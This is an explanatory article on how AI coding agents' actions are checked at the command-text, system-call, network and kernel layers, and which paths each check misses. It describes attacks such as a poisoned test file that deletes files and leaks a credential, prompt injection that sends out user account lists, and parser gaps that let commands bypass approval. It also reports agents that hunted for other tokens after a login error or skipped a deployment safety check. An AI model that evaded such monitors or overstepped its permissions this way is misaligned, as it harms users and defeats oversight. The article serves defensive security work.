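# Checking AI agent actions: command text, system calls, capabilities and real-world effects

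## How an agent's action travels from text to effect

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools in repeated steps. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, reads that text, carries out any tool calls in it (requests with a name and arguments, such as a request to run a command) and returns the results to the model for the next step. Such agents write and test software, administer servers and handle mail, often on the machine where their users keep private files and passwords. Checking an agent's actions means deciding whether to allow each one. The decision can be based on the text of the command, the requests the resulting program makes to the operating system, its network traffic, the rights it has or the changes it would leave behind.

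At first, a person usually checked an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Auto mode gives the approval decision to a second model. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The information available to software making this decision depends on the stage at which it checks the action.

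### One command, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests, the small programs that check whether its code works. The request is routine, but a stranger has added some lines to one of the test files. When the test runs, those lines delete a file in the developer's home directory, outside the project. They also read a credential (a key to a cloud account) and send it to an unknown server. The agent did not write the test file and has not read it.

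The experiments in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) included 85 attacks much like this. Each put a script into a real software project that caused harm when the agent ran the test suite or imported the project's code while working on an ordinary bug report. Across all 340 attacks in the experiments, including 255 that used other routes, 99.41% succeeded against an unsupervised agent.

The action begins as text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that produces it. The harness assembles a list of messages from its standing instructions, the user's request, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model extends the list. If the new text contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit.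 Here the model's output names the shell tool and gives it one argument, `pytest`, a common Python test runner. A text check, which decides based on the written command or tool call, runs at this point, before anything outside the harness has changed.

The harness then passes the string to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell fills in variables, expands wildcards into file names, splits compound commands and searches a list of directories for the named program. The operation can already differ from what the text suggests at this stage. Pirch and colleagues point out that a third-party add-on that can alter the list of directories can make a trusted tool's name run a different program. Other tools bypass the shell. A built-in file editor, for example, may write to disk directly from the harness.

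Next the shell calls the kernel to start a process. The kernel is the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, devices and the network. The new process runs the test runner, which finds, loads and executes the project's test files. The planted lines become instructions to the computer only at this point. They can start further processes, which all descend from the original short command but don't appear in its text.

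A process can compute freely in its own memory, but to touch a file or the network it must make a system call, a request to the kernel. Even a simple utility makes a large number of these, most of them harmless reads of program files and libraries. Among the many that the test run produces, one removes the file in the home directory, another opens the credential for reading and a third opens a connection. The kernel compares each with the rights of the account under which the process runs. The developer may delete her own files and read her own keys, so the kernel complies. (Capabilities, which tie rights to a task instead of an account, address this weakness.)

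The next stage is the effects, which are changes or disclosures that matter outside the agent. The file is gone, and whoever runs the unknown server has a working key. The test runner still prints the number of tests that passed, the harness appends this to the message list, and the model continues from a normal-looking result. Joos and Pradel observed the same pattern with a tool described as a patch validator, which validated patches but also deleted a system file. Neither the call nor the output showed the deletion, and two defences that relied on the prompt or the tool calls failed to stop it.

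The two harmful acts leave different traces at each point on this route:

| Where the check looks | The deletion | The leaked credential | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text | Nothing; the text is `pytest` | Nothing | What the test files do |
| System calls | A request to remove a file, with its path | A credential file opened, then a connection to a numeric address | The purpose of either act; the content of encrypted traffic |
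| Network traffic | Nothing | The destination; also the content, if a proxy decrypts it | Changes on the local machine |
| Resulting state | A file that existed before is absent | Nothing on the local machine | Which process acted, and what left the machine |

Only the system calls contain some trace of both the deletion and the leak, and the leak is hard to recognise there. Joos and Pradel note that installing a package from a public registry and sending secrets to an attacker both appear at this level as a connection to some address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. They recover the web address and the content by forcing all traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. Comparing files before and after the run would reveal the deletion but not the leak, because copying a secret leaves the original unchanged.

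### The reference monitor

Security engineers measure such checks against a standard from a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. In that study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed that a reference monitor should stand between every program and everything it might use. Its rules can be pictured as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, program or device, and the permitted operations in each cell. For the poisoned test run, the cell for the test process and the developer's home directory ought to be empty.

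Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces the matrix. It must be tamper-proof, since an altered check guarantees nothing. It must check every reference, and any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough that its analysis and tests can be shown to be complete, because otherwise no one can know that the first two conditions hold.

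A commercial Honeywell system of the day failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was working on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

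Complete mediation means that every relevant action goes through the check, so it depends on which actions count as relevant. A harness can check the text of every tool call and still miss the deletion in the example, because the deletion is not a tool call. The check must also happen before the action takes effect. Joos and Pradel ran their malicious validator against a monitor that recorded system events and killed any process it classified as dangerous. The monitor correctly identified the deletion, but only after the file was gone.

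A control can also mediate an action and still make the wrong decision about it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) present *guardscope*, a framework for measuring which actions a control covers. They count an action as checked if its channel crosses the control, whatever the control decides. By that standard, the kernel checked every system call in the test run, even though it allowed them all.

Many current agents fall short of Anderson's first requirement. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar systems. In many such agents, the model, tools, memory and file access share one zone of trust, and the security policy may be only written instructions to the model or checks inside the same application. Pirch and colleagues recommend controlling the model's actions whatever its intentions, as an operating system does with its users.

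### The semantic gap

Even a check that every action must pass has to connect what it can observe with what its rule is about. Security researchers call this distance the semantic gap. The term is older than agents and was used for monitors placed beneath a virtual machine, which observed transfers to a disk and had to reconstruct the files those transfers belonged to.

Checks on command text and checks at the kernel each lack information that some rules depend on. A rule may forbid deleting anything outside the project, but the command text `pytest` doesn't show which files will be deleted. A check at the kernel has the operation and the path, but not the purpose, which is needed to enforce a rule against doing more than the task requires. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a monitoring tool, gives the example of a request to find and fix a bug in a login module.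 At the kernel, this appears as a series of opened files and the start of a compiler and a Python process, and sabotage of the same module could look much the same. In one trial, a project's documentation led an agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The tool merged the 521 recorded events into 37, and a second model then judged that they did not fit the agent's stated goal.

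*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects supply to coding agents. Of 2,116 statements, 64% were rules about what the agent should or should not do, and 83% of those rules concerned something a system could observe, such as a command, a connection, the contents of a file or the order of events. Only 26.4% of the observable rules spelled out everything needed to enforce them. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval. A language model assigned the labels, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Most of the rules concern working habits more than security, so the percentages don't describe security policy as a whole. They do suggest that a fixed list of rules, written before anyone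 knows the project or the task, will cover a minority of what developers want.

Whether an action is appropriate can also depend on what the user requested. Joos and Pradel give the example of adding a line to the file that configures a user's shell. An agent needs to do this if the user asked it to change the shell's search path, but the same write is a warning sign if the user asked it to correct the project's documentation.

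### Error, deception and opposition

How well a check works depends on why the agent takes a dangerous action. Anthropic lists four possible reasons: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. Overeagerness and honest mistakes both count here as agent error, because nobody tries to hide the action in either case.

Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes several such errors. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to alter the structure of a production database. The effects of such commands are usually clear from their text, so a text check has a fair chance of catching them. The hard part is judging whether the user wanted the deletion.

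In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in content it reads. The attacker can plan in advance how to disguise a harmful action. In the AgentSight trial, the theft was disguised as a necessary step in building the software. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's source code and default settings. Such an attacker usually cannot see the check's results while the agent is running.

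An agent working against the check sees each refusal, can try another version of the command and can write its own programs. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice, but an agent can also bypass a control just because it is trying to finish its task. In one case adapted from Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another, an agent repeated a failed deployment with an option that skips the safety check. It would therefore be unwise to reserve strong checks for models that someone already suspects.

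Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) found that the systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones. The malicious user it described already had legitimate access and could write programs, and so could use the computer itself to break in. An agent with a shell has the same access and ability.

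The planted lines in the test file could have had any of these origins. An agent might have written a clean-up routine with the wrong path and carelessly added an upload for debugging. Injected text might have led it to add the lines, or it might have hidden them in a test because test runs are allowed without review. The origin makes little difference at the kernel, which receives the same request to remove the file in each case, but it can determine the result of a text check. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the tools' outputs, and is instructed to evaluate any script the agent wrote before the agent runs it. The tool calls contain the text of a test file the agent wrote, but not of one that arrived with the repository.

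### Purpose against coverage

Moving a check from the text toward the kernel therefore gives it less information about an action's purpose and more about what happens. Toyoda and colleagues make a similar comparison. A gateway in front of the tools can inspect each request in full, but an agent's programs can open connections that bypass it. Kernel monitoring records nearly every action of the agent's processes, but the records lack the content of messages and are mixed with the activity of unrelated programs. How many routes each position covers has to be measured.

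Designers can reduce this trade-off by passing context down to the lower levels. AgentSight links a model's output to later system calls by tracking which process started which, comparing timing, and matching file names or addresses. AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge system calls that its stored rules and earlier decisions do not settle. It gives the model the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation for that call.

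Designers disagree about whether the judging model should see the agent's explanation. Joos and Pradel consider it important because it gives the reason for the call. Anthropic removes the agent's own words from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also found that including those words along with tool outputs lowered performance on its test set of overeager actions. The choice hardly matters for the poisoned test, because the agent's explanation would be sincere. Anthropic's caution looks better founded when an agent is trying to defeat the check, since the explanation is the obvious place to lie. Using a language model as the judge, at any level, is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can yet analyse one completely enough to show that it decides correctly in every case.

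## Naming the effects to prevent and the paths that lead to them

Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what must not happen before choosing where to check for it. The developer in the example wants her files to survive, but a rule such as "never run `rm`", the usual Unix command for deleting files, only names a command, and the poisoned test deletes a file although the agent's text never mentions `rm`. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes it as a common misunderstanding that a rule against one delete command means an agent can never delete files. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code likewise explains that a rule against a shell command stops the form the model usually writes but is not a security boundary around the program, because the program can be started in other ways.

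A better rule states the effect: nothing that runs on the agent's behalf may delete a file outside the project. Someone then has to find every way the agent could cause that effect. The channels it acts through, such as the shell, the file editor and the network, are few enough to list. Listing forbidden sequences of steps would never end, because the model chooses each step as it goes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes tasks that took from a handful of steps to thousands, and two runs of the same task can differ.

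### From losses to rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives such rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method used in aviation and other high-risk fields to find accidents that arise when parts interact, even if each part works correctly. In the paper's example, an agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. Although nobody has attacked the agent and every tool works correctly, the agent moves a conflicting work meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues.

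The designers start by listing the people affected, here the user and the other people at the meeting, and what each of them values. They then turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Next, the designers look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses are worth addressing and write requirements. Finally, they turn each requirement into a rule that software can check. The requirement to leave out private information becomes a rule that an event's details are private to its attendees, that anything derived from those details is at least as private, and that no email may contain data its recipient isn't allowed to see.

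Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for every violation up to a set number of steps. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none once the rules were added, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. This result applies only to the model, because they left building an engine that applies the rules to running agents for future work. It also depends on the calendar agent having three tools and no shell, so that software intercepting every tool call intercepts everything the agent can do. In the developer's case, the same interception would have allowed the `pytest` call. They restrict their method to agents with one narrow task because they think it is too hard to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents.

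Government guidance recommends the same analysis. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also advises operators to write explicit "do-not-do" rules and to rank actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance recommends denying the agent write access to logs. Unlike a list of forbidden commands, this does not require operators to predict how the clean-up will be worded.

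Anthropic also names some of its auto mode's refusals by effect. For example, making content public counts as data exfiltration if the user may consider that content confidential.

For the poisoned test run, the analysis gives two rules:

- Nothing that runs on the agent's behalf may delete or overwrite a file outside the project.
- The contents of the cloud credential may go to the cloud provider and nowhere else.

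Neither rule refers to a tool. The effects they prevent differ in how reversible they are. A backup can restore the file, but the key can't be made secret again once a stranger has read it. The developer can only cancel the key and hope the stranger hasn't already used it.

### What a check would have to observe

Developers already write many rules for their agents, and these call for very different checks. Zheng and colleagues sorted 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 projects by what a system would have to observe to enforce them. For 38% of the rules, the system would need to see the contents of files, for 29% a single system event, and for 16% several events. The other 17% concern only reasoning, communication or style.

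The rule "Always explain your reasoning before changes" is about conversation. No command or system call corresponds to an explanation, so only a person or a model that reads the transcript can decide whether the agent complied.

The rule "Prefer const over let" concerns two JavaScript keywords for declaring variables. A linter, which inspects source code, can find violations in the saved file. A text check can also find them in the new code when the agent's editing tool receives that code as an argument. ActPlane's kernel checks detect that a process wrote to the file but don't inspect what it wrote.

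"Never push to main directly" forbids sending changes straight to a project's main branch. A text check can catch the push command in its ordinary form. A kernel check on newly started programs also catches the command when a script runs it, but a rule that looks for the program `git` would miss a custom-built client. The server that hosts the repository is the best place to enforce the rule, because every push has to arrive there, whichever program sent it.

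Enforcing "Run the full test suite before committing" requires a record of earlier events. In the version that Zheng and colleagues wrote for one real project, the kernel kills any attempt to commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. A text check could keep track of earlier commands, but it would miss an edit that a script made in between. Other rules, such as the one about the cloud credential, forbid sending data from a file of secrets over the network, and enforcing them requires tracking where that data could have gone. ActPlane labels any process that reads the file, passes the label on to whatever that process writes or starts, and refuses connections from any process that carries the label.

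Of the observable rules, 73.6% depend on facts about the project or the current task that even a suitable layer lacks. The rule about pushing to main is complete as written, but "Never modify upstream source code" does not specify which directories hold that code. Rules that span several events need outside context most often, in 95% of cases, compared with 58% for rules about file contents. At least one of these multi-event rules appears in 81% of the projects.

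Zheng and colleagues let an agent supply the context, since it has already read the repository. A coding agent turned all 607 rules about single or multiple events into rules that ActPlane accepted, for about three cents each. Acceptance only means that the syntax is valid, and in the enforcement experiments, most wrongful blocks came from rules that the agent had translated too broadly. Zheng and colleagues also trust rules that an agent writes for itself only as protection against its own mistakes. A rule that has to hold against a hostile agent, as both rules for the test run do, must be in force before that agent starts, so that the agent can add restrictions but not remove any.

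### Fifteen routes and eight placements

Once the effects are named, the next step is to list the paths that lead to them. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont's guidance for its staff, describes two paths to a file. Claude Code can use its built-in file tools, or it can run shell commands, which may start other programs. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. The university says the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox limits everything Claude reads.

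Toyoda and colleagues compiled a longer list, of 15 action paths, for *guardscope*. They worked backwards from the ways real harnesses cause effects and had two language models propose and review candidates. Nothing proves the list is complete. Many entries involve tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent from the same machine or over a network.

They then derived which paths a control can check from each of eight placements. One is a bare harness with no control at all. Three use a gateway, a server that relays the agent's calls to tool servers: the gateway alone, the gateway with all other outgoing traffic blocked, and the same arrangement with local tool servers also routed through it. Three sit inside the harness, as its own permission rules, as those rules combined with a gateway, or as a policy engine that inspects each call's arguments. The last is in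 the kernel. The three placements inside the harness cover the same paths, so they share a column here:

| Path to an effect | Gateway alone | Gateway, other traffic blocked | Same, with local tool servers | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only changes the harness's memory | missed | missed | missed | checked | missed |
| Harness's own file or network operation | missed | missed | missed | missed | checked |
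| Program the harness starts | missed | missed | missed | checked | checked |
| Background process that outlives its call | missed | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Direct network connection | missed | blocked | blocked | missed | checked |
| Request to a helper service on the same machine | missed | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
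| Tool server over pipes | missed | missed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool server over another local channel | missed | missed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | depends | missed | checked |
| Work handed to another agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Task submitted to a scheduler or daemon | missed | missed | missed | missed | depends |
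| Effect of model output without a tool call | missed | depends | depends | missed | checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | depends | missed | checked |
| Request from a tool server to the harness | missed | missed | missed | missed | checked |

"Blocked" means something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stops the action without evaluating it. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the operator connects the parts.

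Five paths bypass every check placed above the kernel: the harness's own operations, background processes, local helper services, scheduled tasks and requests from a tool server. Combining a gateway with harness rules therefore adds information about each call but covers none of these five. A kernel check can in principle cover 13 of the 15 paths unconditionally. Of the other two, it cannot observe a tool that only changes the harness's memory, and it catches a scheduled task only if the task passes a monitored point when it runs.

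The derivation should be tested against each product. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools as an example of the harness's own operations, which controls inside the harness supposedly miss. Anthropic's documentation describes permission rules that check those tools by file path, so for Claude Code, at least, they belong among the checked paths.

### Comparing a control's records with the kernel's

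A control's log lists the decisions the control made, so it omits actions that never reached the control. guardscope compares the log with an independent record from Tracee, a sensor in the host's kernel. guardscope first analyses the control's source code to predict which paths the control can check. It then replays a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness, without a model, so that every run performs the same actions.

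Before a run counts, the control must refuse one forbidden action and log the refusal. Otherwise a control that was still starting up would appear to have missed everything. During the run, each tool call carries identifiers that link it to the control's decisions. An action that appears in the kernel record but has no logged decision counts as bypassed. If the control reports a refusal, guardscope also confirms that the kernel record contains no trace of the refused action.

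The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over pipes, the harness's own operations, and direct network connections. Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions.

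The kernel placement gave almost the opposite result. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, one of which it refused by killing a program as it started, and missed all seven tool calls. A control in the kernel checks only the events it is attached to, and ActPlane was not attached to the channels those calls used. It also missed a message sent over UDP, a network protocol that needs no connection first, because of a known gap in its coverage. The figure of 13 paths is therefore an upper limit for a control in the kernel, and ActPlane fell well short of it. Together, the two deployments would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, which supports what Toyoda and colleagues recommend, pairing a control in the harness with one in the kernel.

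The entries for the other 11 paths in the table, including every entry marked "depends", are based on reasoning about the designs. A check may also have given the wrong result, and one successful refusal is little evidence that a control would stop an attacker.

### A path inventory for the test run

An inventory for a particular deployment lists each route and the controls that apply to it. Suppose the agent running the poisoned tests is Claude Code on the developer's Linux laptop, with one local tool server. She has written permission rules that keep the file tools inside the project and away from the credential. She has also turned on the shell sandbox, which is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. By default, it lets them write only to the project and a temporary directory, but she can add other directories.

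| Route | Permission rules | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command that names the file | Stop the usual forms of the command | Blocks the deletion; blocks reading the key only if she lists it |
| Program started by an allowed command, such as the poisoned test | Do not apply | Same limits |
| Process still running after the tests end | Do not apply | Same limits |
| Built-in file tools | Decide by file path | Does not apply |
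| Built-in web fetching | Decide by domain | Does not apply |
| Local tool server | Can refuse a tool, but not limit what the server does | Does not apply; the server has her full access |
| Hooks and helper commands that Claude Code starts itself | No tool call to check | Does not apply; they have her full access |
| Command excluded from the sandbox or retried outside it | The main check left | Does not apply |
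| Task given to a scheduler or container service | Stop the usual forms of the command | Depends on whether it blocks the file or socket used to submit the task |

In this set-up, the poisoned test can't delete the file in the home directory, but it might still leak the credential. When a sandboxed command first needs an unfamiliar domain, Claude Code may ask the developer, who could approve the connection out of habit. Listing the credential as unreadable is safer, because a process that can't read the credential can't send it.

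The agent can also combine routes, reading a secret with one permitted tool and publishing it with another. Doshi and colleagues cite such a case, in which hidden instructions led an agent to read files in a private code repository and post their contents in a public one. For the credential rule, the developer therefore has to consider every route that can read the key together with every route that can send data out.

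She could close several of the gaps by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic notes that this also brings the file tools, local tool servers and hooks inside the boundary. A remote tool server would still act on its own machine with its own rights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that tools may operate beyond what an agent's monitoring covers, so remote tools need their own rows.

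The inventory can also go out of date when the agent is updated. Claude Code did not check files that shell commands read through input redirection until version 2.1.257, or files written by `tee`, a utility that copies output to a file, until version 2.1.269. Each entry therefore needs a version number and a new test after an update.

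## Checking the text of commands and tool calls

The permission rules in the developer's set-up are text checks. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes how many terminal agents combine a denylist of commands the agent must never run, which overrides everything else, with an allowlist of commands it may run without asking. Commands on neither list go to a person or, increasingly, to a second model. Text checks therefore range from a search for a forbidden word to a model's judgment of whether the user would want the command.

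### Patterns and lists

The simplest check searches the command for a fixed string or a regular expression (a pattern that can match many different strings). It matches characters without distinguishing program names, file names and quoted text. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such patterns on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. The patterns took a hundredth of a millisecond per command and blocked no harmless commands, but they caught only 17% of the dangerous ones. They work better against attackers who copy existing scripts. On a collection of published exploit scripts, which tend to repeat the same destructive phrases, the patterns outscored the much more elaborate checker that Liu and colleagues had built.

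An entry on an allowlist or denylist usually names a program, sometimes with a pattern for its arguments. A denylist permits any command its author did not think of. Chen and Lin used a tool called ShellSieve to test 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the denylists meant to prevent it did not block an equivalent command. An omission from an allowlist causes an interruption rather than the loss of a file, because an allowlist refuses any command that isn't on it.

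An allowlist entry approves a program by name, but the same program can do very different things with different arguments. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the checkers of eight production coding agents, under a read-only policy, on 55 cases in which a utility normally used to inspect files would write a file or start another program. The best checker allowed 9 of the 55 and the worst allowed 47.

Users also loosen their lists to avoid the prompts. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by June. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a language interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any script. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, but Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to ignore is bound to be incomplete.

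Many rules don't fit a list. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in projects' instruction files with the permission patterns that Claude Code offers. These patterns can match a command, a path or a domain, but they can't inspect content, as "never commit secrets" requires, or check the state of a system. A classifier estimated that the built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested that this estimate was too high.

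### Parsing the command

A parser turns the command into a syntax tree, which separates programs from their arguments, shows where output goes, and splits commands that are joined together or nested. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) combined the shell's own syntax check with a search for the named program. Together they never rejected a valid command and caught half of the invalid ones. A valid command can still be harmful, so a security check also has to interpret the tree.

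CARE, the checker by Liu and colleagues, does this in steps. It first undoes wrappers, quoting and simple encodings. It then parses the result and computes four risk scores between 0 and 1: for what the command does, which paths it touches, which of 139 known risky patterns it matches, and how suspicious its structure is. The total is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

total = w₁ · meaning + w₂ · paths + w₃ · patterns + w₄ · structure

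CARE allows commands scoring below a lower threshold and refuses those scoring above an upper one. A language model can decide on commands that score between the two. The path score depends on the kind of access. Reading a system file scores low and writing to it scores high, while both reading and writing a file of secrets score high.

Without the model, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous commands and blocked 1.8% of the safe ones, taking about a third of a millisecond per command. Removing the analysis of the tree's structure lowered detection only to 73.2%, but removing the path scores lowered it to 52.7%, and removing the classification of what commands do lowered it to 42.3%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowledge about commands and files, which somebody has to write down and maintain. Consulting the model on 23 unclear commands kept three safe ones from being blocked and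 caught no more attacks.

A parser also fails when it reads a command differently from the shell. All eight agents that Li studied parse the command string with their own software, approve it based on that reading, and then pass the original string to a shell, which parses it again. Li traced the wrong approvals to 17 root causes, seven of which were differences in parsing. In one product, a match with an allow rule also switched off the operating-system sandbox that would have contained the mistake. When two frontier models drove the eight agents, all 16 combinations produced effects that the policy forbade, 14 of them despite restriction rules that the tester had set. Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval, 113 of them in OpenClaw.

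### Typed arguments

A typed tool call replaces the free-form string with named fields, each limited to one kind of value. For example, a tool for deleting files might accept only a single path. The check resolves the path and compares it with the project directory to decide whether to allow the deletion, and no shell reinterprets the value afterwards. However, someone must build a tool for each operation, and the agent can't perform operations that nobody foresaw.

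Li built a compromise called ShellPlan. It translates a restricted part of the shell language once into a typed plan, checks each program's arguments against a specification of what they may do, and starts the programs directly from the plan, without a shell that would parse the command a second time. ShellPlan let through none of 4,174 attack cases in six test suites. In trials with ten models, none of 90 attacks succeeded, compared with 62 of 90 without a check, and the median delay was 1.28 milliseconds per task.

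ShellPlan's guarantee covers only programs for which someone has written a specification. Li also left data theft out of scope, so ShellPlan would not protect the developer's cloud credential. Typed fields are also weaker when the value is itself code. The text that an agent passes to a file editor has the same type whatever it contains, so a harmful line can pass the type check and do its damage later, when something runs the file.

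### A model as the judge

A language model can weigh a command against the user's request, which no list or parser does. Used as an all-purpose filter, it is a mediocre one. Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of check on the same 549 commands, in a set-up where the check receives the command but not the user's request:

| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Mean time per command |
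|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
| Rule list in four layers | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE, with a model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |
| General coding model as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |

Granite Guardian caught the most attacks but also blocked nearly half of everything that wasn't an attack. Llama Guard 3, a model for moderating conversations, caught only 40% of attacks. Larger judges are slower. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 3.3 seconds per decision when a frontier model decided whether to approve actions from text alone.

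Claude Code's auto mode is the most widely studied judge of this kind. Anthropic released it on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and its second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged.

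The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as irreversible deletion, disabling logs and running production deployments. They also include guidance on recognising consent, which Anthropic limits to what the user authorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not cover a mass deletion.

This gives the user's messages a lot of influence over auto mode's verdicts. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode on a series of tool calls, some of which it refused. When the same instructions were in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That is arguably correct, since permission comes from the user, but it offers no protection when a user pastes in a stranger's instructions.

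### What the text leaves open

After a check approves a command, the shell often changes it before running it, by filling in variables and wildcards and by replacing any embedded commands with their output. This process can easily produce more or fewer arguments than the command's author expected, according to *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), which describes it mathematically. To determine the final arguments, a check needs the files and variables as they will be when the shell processes the command, and the only way to get an embedded command's output is to run it.

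Even a command's final arguments may show little about its effects, because a permitted program can start others. Wu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to clean and rebuild a project. The agent proposes the same build command in two workspaces, but one project's build file deletes old build output, while the other's deletes the source code and the repository's history. A check that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

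Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 dangerous tasks, in each of which a project tool deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. Every task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that read the whole conversation reduced the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm from 71.6% without any approval to 17.6%. But it also blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe twins, because it was refusing unfamiliar tools in general. Auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model for that test, so the figures are better evidence about the design than about the product.

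A check can also try to read the files a command refers to, as Anthropic's classifier does with the agent's own scripts. Wu and colleagues had the approver use these files to predict the command's effects. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the share of twins blocked stayed at 61.8%. The predictions left the approver unsure, and it refused in such cases.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

Suppose a check could read every file that a command might use. It still could not judge every command correctly. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute for every program. *Implementing and Executing Static Analysis Using LLVM and CodeChecker* (2024) paraphrases it as "all interesting questions about program behaviour are undecidable". Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, carries the argument over to a gatekeeper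 that reads an agent's code and to actions such as deleting a file. Applied to the developer's first rule, it has four premises:

1. The agent may submit programs in a general-purpose language, with no fixed limit on how long they run.
2. The rule concerns behaviour, here deleting a file outside the project, however the code is written.
3. Some programs break the rule and others keep it.
4. From the code alone, the check must reach the right verdict on every program.

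Suppose some check C satisfies the fourth premise. For any program M and input w, we can write a program P that first runs M on w, without outside effects, and then deletes the file. P breaks the rule exactly when M stops on w, so C's verdict on P shows whether M stops on w.

Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can predict, for all programs, whether a program will stop or run forever. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist, and neither can C.

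If a program deletes the file when run, that proves a violation, but running it any number of times without a deletion doesn't prove that it will never delete the file. A rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret is even harder to check. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can confirm every violation of this rule, and that none can confirm every case of compliance.

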